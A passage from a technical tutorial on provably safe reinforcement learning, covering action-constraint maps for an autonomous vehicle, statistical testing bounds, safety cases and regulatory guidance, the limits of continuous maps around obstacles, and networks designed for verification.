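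Weak braking is harder to allow for than delayed braking, because braking strength depends on the road, the load and wear. The controller can compare commanded and measured acceleration. If they differ by more than the model assumes, A(s) no longer guarantees safety, and the vehicle should slow down well before it next needs to stop.

### Learned maps need verification again

A learned map is itself a large neural network, so guaranteeing its behaviour would again require a verifier, and its size makes verification difficult. The on/off method for ReLU neurons also doesn't cover FlowPG's coupling layers, because they multiply by exponentials of network outputs.

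Most engineers will do what FlowPG does and check every action before executing it. They then need to show only that the checker is correct and the fallback works, whatever the map produces. If the check is too slow to run at every step, they can only test the map beforehand and estimate how often it fails.

If the map produces a forbidden action with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

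n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a violation, the rate could still be 0.3%. For the vehicle to have a 99% chance of 1,000 steps without a violation, the rate must be below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trials to show. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

At the fastest speed Hung and colleagues measured for FlowPG, a computer could generate three billion actions in about two and a half days, enough to show a failure rate below one in a billion. Making the trials resemble real use is harder. The engineer has to test the map together with the trained policy, and repeat the test after any retraining.

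The steps within one episode aren't independent, so a thousand violation-free episodes of a thousand steps each are closer to a thousand trials than to a million. They support an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of episodes with a violation. After repairing the map to fix a violation, the engineer must run new trials, because passing the same ones again is weak evidence that the policy is safe in other states.

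Random trials can also miss dangerous situations that are rare. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending much time in unsafe zones. They tested it from random starting positions and again from positions 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle:

| | Requirement | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle |
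|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed the targeted test, and its pass on the random test is doubtful. With 500 trials, a measured rate of 60.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 65%. The vehicle is also required not to stay in an unsafe zone for more than 20 steps, and an average of 15.5 doesn't show that every mission met this limit.

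### What safety assessors ask for

Imrie and colleagues used this vehicle to illustrate AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The procedure has six stages: defining the scope, writing the safety requirements, planning the data, training, verification and deployment. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they work. After deployment, a log records the sequence of states that led to each failure.

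The paper itself shows why the separate team should read the formulas as well as the test results. It uses the code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed formal requirements swap the two, so read literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward formula also subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. Both are probably misprints, since the reported results fit the intended meaning, but a similar mistake in a constraint map would make it enforce the wrong rule in every state.

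In aviation, a European Union Aviation Safety Agency paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system is for, what it should not be used for and where the limits of its operating conditions lie. They should also ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant will detect deteriorating performance, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour in service. The amount of evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

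The detailed rules are not yet final. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with systems that operate without a human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems in road vehicles on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the working group said the drafts rely more on these and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its system is safe, and a constraint map can support part of that argument.

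For the braking vehicle, the top claim might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle in its lane on a dry road. Several smaller claims support it. The proof of the invariant set shows that an allowed action always leaves room to stop, and the formula for the map shows that the policy takes only allowed actions. Calibration data must show that the position error stays below 0.2 m, and brake tests must show that the vehicle can decelerate at 2 m/s². The grid test checks the code.

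An assessor can check the argument about the map in minutes, and the argument remains valid when the developers retrain the policy. This is useful because EASA lists model updates among the reasons AI systems are hard to assure. The map also shows precisely where the system should not be used, such as on roads too slippery for the assumed braking. It does not show whether the vehicle completes its journeys or how a human supervisor should take over, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

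### A checklist of failures and their signs

Some of these signs appear in tests before use, and others only in the records of a working vehicle.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A(s) leaves out a hazard | Collisions or near misses while the log shows no violations |
| The model of the dynamics is too optimistic | The measured next state is closer to danger than the predicted one |
| A(s) is empty | The lower limit exceeds the upper limit, or the fallback takes over |
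| A(s) is too tight | No violations, but a low return and actions that stay at the limit |
| One map in a chain undoes another | The final action breaks a constraint whose map came earlier |
| The sensor error is larger than assumed | Sensors disagree by more than the tolerance |
| An attacker alters the readings | The position changes by more than the vehicle could have moved, though a patient attacker can avoid this |
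| The formula or code is wrong | The grid test finds a state from which the vehicle can't stop |
| Tanh saturates | Actions exactly equal to the limit, or an infinite log density in training |
| The network's output is not a number | The action fails the test "between the limits" |
| The deployed network differs from the verified one | The same input gives clearly different outputs on two computers |
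| The brakes are late or weak | The measured deceleration lags behind the command or falls short of it |
| A learned map is inaccurate | The violation rate before projection rises, or is higher in targeted tests than in random ones |

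## Weighing expressiveness, verifiability and performance

A vehicle that always brakes fully would pass almost every check in the table above, but nobody would want to use it. To compare policies fairly, an engineer needs to assess three quantities separately. *Expressiveness* is the range of behaviours a policy can represent. *Verifiability* covers which properties someone can prove about the policy, for which states and over how many steps, and how much time and labour the proof takes. *Performance* is the return the policy earns after training.

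At 3 m/s and 3 m from the wall, a policy that always brakes fully is trivial to verify and covers 2.25 m. The best policy within the stopping-distance constraint covers almost 3 m. A policy that ignores the wall covers 3 m and crashes. If the reward counts only distance, the last two policies earn nearly the same return.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, found a similar problem in CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They selected six policies with near-maximal returns and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

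### Why a continuous map can't skip a gap

Suppose the vehicle can also steer, and an obstacle blocks the middle of the road. The turn command runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and any turn between −0.3 and 0.3 hits the obstacle. The allowed set consists of two separate intervals, [−1, −0.3] ∪ [0.3, 1].

The latent action can be any real number, so the latent space is connected. If a continuous map sends z = −1 to a turn of −0.6 and z = 1 to a turn of 0.6, then some z in between must give a turn of exactly 0. A map that reaches both sides therefore also produces every turn in the gap. A larger network doesn't change this as long as the map is continuous.

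A map can make such turns rare by crossing the gap steeply. If its slope never exceeds L, crossing a gap of width 0.6 takes up a latent interval at least 0.6/L wide. For a standard Gaussian z and a policy that turns left and right equally often, the smallest possible leakage is:

| Largest slope of the map | Share of turns that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.24% |
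| 24,000 | 0.001% |

These figures follow from a theorem in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022). The theorem holds for any number of latent dimensions. The leakage falls if the policy turns one way more often than the other. With a slope of 10 and only 1% of turns to the left, the leakage can be as low as 0.17%.

Steep maps cause numerical trouble. At a slope of 24,000, a latent interval 0.000025 wide covers the whole gap, so small rounding errors in z become large errors in the turn. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini et al., 2019) proves that this is unavoidable when the latent region can't be deformed into the target region without tearing or gluing, because a flow can then approach the target only by becoming ever closer to non-invertible. The paper warns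 that the densities computed by such a flow may be inaccurate, which is a problem for Soft Actor-Critic.

### Keep one side, choose a side, or accept leakage

The simplest solution is to allow only right turns. The map a = 0.65 + 0.35 tanh(z) does this by keeping a between 0.3 and 1, and the proof is the same as for the braking interval. The return is lower whenever the left route is shorter. If a parked car blocks the right, the vehicle has to stop even though the left is open.

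A separate discrete decision keeps both routes. The policy network outputs a probability p of going right, the program draws a side, and a hand-written map for that side produces the turn. Both maps output only allowed turns, so the proof still holds for any network weights. The density also stays exact, and for a right turn it is p times the density of the right-hand map. Papamakarios and colleagues state the underlying condition that the latent distribution must have as many separate pieces as the target.

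Gradients can't pass through the random choice of side, but with only two sides the program can evaluate both. If the critic estimates a return of 12 on the right and 10 on the left, raising the probability p of going right by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the expected return. Evaluating every option takes much more computation when there are many pieces. A plan that passes ten obstacles can have 1,024 routes, although a policy that decides one obstacle at a time compares only two options at each decision.

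In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) apply a similar idea using projection. A classifier estimates which allowed region is nearest to the network's proposal, and a projection layer moves the proposal into that region. As long as at least one region isn't empty, the output is allowed however poorly the classifier is trained. They tested it on systems much like the braking vehicle, where a commanded acceleration changes position and speed. The policies stayed safe throughout the verified sets and had about a third of the loss of an earlier method that repairs unsafe networks. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that the invariant sets their method requires are hard to obtain except for simple systems. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) also builds either-or rules into a network, using convex relaxations.

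A discrete decision makes the policy's action jump between neighbouring states. Suppose the vehicle goes right whenever it is to the right of the centre line. Close to the line, a sensor error of a few centimetres can reverse the decision at every step, so that the vehicle weaves towards the obstacle. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) demonstrates this sensitivity to noise in policies trained with two standard algorithms.

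Making the policy continuous doesn't solve the problem. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (Berkane, Bisoffi and colleagues, 2019) describes the well-known result that no continuous rule without memory can steer a vehicle round an obstacle to a target from every starting point. Some starting points lead round the left and others round the right, and a vehicle that starts on the border between them never reaches the target.

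Both papers use *hysteresis*, meaning the controller stores its last choice and changes it only for a clear reason. For example, the vehicle might switch from right to left only when it is more than 20 cm to the left of the line. This adds one bit of memory, so a proof has to cover just two cases per state. If the allowed set comes from an invariant set, constant switching can't cause a collision, but it wastes time and may force the vehicle to stop.

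The remaining option is to use one continuous map, usually a learned flow, accept that it leaks, and check every action before executing it. The proof then depends only on the check and the fallback. The policy can use both routes, but projection moves each leaked turn to −0.3 or 0.3, where the vehicle only just clears the obstacle. This option makes sense when nobody can describe the pieces well enough to write a map for each.

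### How much does structure cost?

A universal approximation theorem states that large enough networks can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. HardNet's correction layer preserves this property under independent linear limits. Zhao and colleagues prove the same for any number of linear limits, and Min and Azizan prove it for general convex sets if a solver computes the projection. All three results require every state to have an allowed output.

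These theorems address the reasonable worry that a constraint layer might rule out good policies along with unsafe ones, but they guarantee little about training. For the braking vehicle, with two inputs and one output, one of Min and Azizan's results guarantees a small average error over the states using layers only three neurons wide, provided there are enough layers. Training is unlikely to find such a network. The theorems also cover only deterministic policies, so they don't show that a constrained policy can represent every useful distribution of actions. And because they require convex sets, they don't apply to the obstacle with two ways round.

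Constraints can even improve accuracy when they carry information. Min and Azizan trained networks to fit a function from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 with HardNet and 1.85 with an ordinary network, because the constraints gave HardNet information about the region without data.

In control tasks, the constrained networks' trajectories had higher costs than those of the unconstrained networks. The cost was 23% higher for HardNet when steering around two obstacles, and about twice as high for CAffNet in a different task. However, part of the difference arose because the unconstrained networks entered forbidden areas, which no safe controller can do. A fair measure of how much the constrained structure reduces performance would compare each network with the best possible safe controller, but neither experiment includes one.

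Invertibility is another possible source of lost performance. The best evidence against this worry comes from Ghugare and Eysenbach, whose 82 tasks include these results:

| Setting | Result for the normalising flow |
|---|---|
| 45 goal-reaching tasks learned from recordings | Better than a Gaussian policy on 40; average score 77% above a comparable flow-matching policy |
| 30 offline reinforcement learning tasks | Better than all five other methods on 15 |
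| A puzzle that needs long sequences of actions | 230% above the next-best method |

The flow also took 0.127 seconds to compute its actions, compared with 1.28 seconds for a diffusion policy. Ghugare and Eysenbach name invertibility as the main limitation of flows, but it evidently didn't limit the flow much here.

Some of their datasets contain several distinct behaviours, so the flows presumably produced a few odd actions that fell between them. An occasional action like this does little harm when there are no safety limits, but it would cause a crash if an obstacle lay in the gap. These results therefore can't show how well flows handle separated safe sets.

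When the allowed set is connected, an engineer can use a learned flow to give the policy a flexible distribution, followed by a hand-written constraint map. The safety proof depends only on the constraint map, so making the policy more expressive doesn't make it harder to prove safe.

### Networks designed for verification

Some researchers keep the verifier and make the network easier to verify.

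Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a flow to describe the inputs. A verifier that searches all possible images often returns a counterexample that looks like random noise. VeriFlow places a flow in front of the network, so that the verifier searches a region of latent space that corresponds to typical images. Its coupling layers only add:

x₁ = z₁

x₂ = z₂ + m(z₁)

If m is a ReLU network, then unlike FlowPG's flow, the whole flow is piecewise linear, so standard verifiers can handle it. VeriFlow also replaces the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which lets linear constraints describe the region of the most typical inputs.

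Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on classifiers for 10 × 10 pixel handwritten digits. With the flow, the counterexamples looked like real sevens and eights. They also proved that a classifier recognises every image in part of the most typical 1% of zeros. On one region, an approximate verifier finished in 20 milliseconds, while an exact verifier timed out after 200 seconds. The classifier loses no accuracy, because the flow only describes its inputs. But the proof does not cover at least 99% of the images, and for a vehicle with a camera, the unusual images may be the dangerous ones.

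Additive layers would limit a learned constraint map that a verifier can check, because they never stretch or shrink space and VeriFlow's final rescaling is the same for every input. The braking vehicle's allowed interval narrows from 4 m/s² to about 1.08 m/s² as the vehicle approaches the wall, so its map would need a scale that changes with the state.

An older approach simplifies the policy's own arithmetic. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, trained *binarised* networks, in which most weights and activations are either −1 or 1, to play Atari games. For the game Q*bert, they tried to prove for 50 images that a tiny change in brightness would not change the chosen action:

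| Network | Average score | Properties proved within 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 2,017 | 0 of 50 |
| Binarised, same architecture | 498 | 39 of 50 |
| Binarised, two extra layers | 2,033 | 26 of 50 |

The extra layers restored the score but reduced the number of proofs by a third. The comparison with the full-precision network is less clean, because that network was checked with a different verifier. The properties were also very weak, since they covered only changes that, summed over all pixels, did not exceed 1% of one pixel's brightness range.

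*Decision trees* are easier to verify. A tree for the braking vehicle might check whether the gap is below 4 m and, if so, whether the speed is above 2.5 m/s. It brakes fully if both are true and coasts otherwise. This tree splits the rectangle of states with gaps from 3.5 to 4.5 m and speeds from 2 to 3 m/s into three rectangles, each with a single action. A verifier can move each one forward in time and split it again. The boundaries in a neural network are usually slanted, so the pieces have more complicated shapes.

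VIPER, a 2018 method, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy, and its developers proved that their CartPole tree was correct for the first 10 steps. VESPA, by König and colleagues, verifies many more steps. When a proof fails, it traces the failing states back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes from those earlier states. On CartPole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

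The average return fell from 496 to 423, but the median only fell to 492, so a minority of the policies account for most of the drop. König and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because retraining episodes ended at step 200, whereas the return covers 500 steps.

On a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, verification did not reduce performance. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. Retraining from ordinary starting positions led to the same proof in 46 runs, so the counterexamples helped less than the repeated training and checking. These tasks have only two and four state variables, and the proofs assume exact equations of motion.

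A proof about a decision tree doesn't automatically apply to the network it imitates. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained groups of agents that send each other messages, turned their policies into trees and verified the trees. They then sampled the original networks' behaviour and found that it deviated from the verified properties by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is good agreement, but it is only an estimate, so the tree itself must be deployed for the proof to apply. Restricting the agents to a fixed set of messages made the trees 12 to 14 percentage points more faithful and verification three to four times faster.

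### Several trade-offs

Marzari and colleagues arrange verification methods by the strength of their guarantees and the expressiveness of the policies they accept. Verification after training involves a trade-off between the two, as the binarised networks show. This trade-off does not extend to constrained policies, because a hand-written map gives the same proof for a network of any size.

Hand-written maps require someone to derive the allowed set, simplify its shape and perhaps give up some allowed actions before training starts. Learned maps avoid much of this work and can handle more irregular shapes, but they still allow some violations, so the controller needs a check at every step. An unconstrained network lets the designer choose any architecture and training method, but that freedom makes the network harder to verify. The right choice depends on how much the engineer knows about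 the hazard.

### A guide for three cases

For a torque limit, the engineer should write the map by hand. If a joint can take 40 newton-metres, a = 40 tanh(z) enforces the limit with a one-line proof, and neither a verifier nor a learned flow can give a stronger guarantee. If the joints share a power supply and the limits are linear, the gauge map gives the same guarantee. Clipping the output would enforce a simple limit equally well, but a map preserves the gradient and gives an exact density during training. Performance is likely to drop only slightly, as it did for Kiemel and Kröger's robot arm.

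When a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, the engineer should first check whether braking connects the two routes. Driving straight ahead is allowed if the vehicle brakes hard enough, so the allowed combinations of turn and acceleration may form a single U-shaped region. An invertible map onto a U exists but is awkward to write, so it is easier to cover the U with three boxes, for passing left, passing right and braking, and let the policy choose a box. Where the boxes overlap, the density of an action is the sum of the contributions from each box. Giving the policy some memory of its last choice prevents the vehicle from weaving.

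If the vehicle can't stop in time, only the left and right boxes remain. Keeping just one makes sense when the route through it is always open and rarely much longer than the other. A learned map with a check is worthwhile when the obstacles have shapes that nobody can divide into boxes, such as those around a robot arm with seven joints.

The hardest hazards to handle are those nobody can state as a rule, such as driving in a way that frightens pedestrians. Without a rule, a constraint map can't exclude the hazard and a verifier can't check for it. Zhao and colleagues warn that relying too much on guarantees like theirs could lead to unsafe behaviour in such cases.

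The engineer can still reduce the harm with a rule about something measurable. Slowing the vehicle near people from 3 to 1 m/s cuts its kinetic energy to a ninth, and a hand-written map can enforce the 1 m/s limit exactly. Within that limit, an ordinary network can learn from penalties based on pedestrians' own ratings. Evidence that the network behaves considerately will have to come from trials with real people, and will be statistical. If the trials go badly, the remaining option is to keep the vehicle away from places where people walk.
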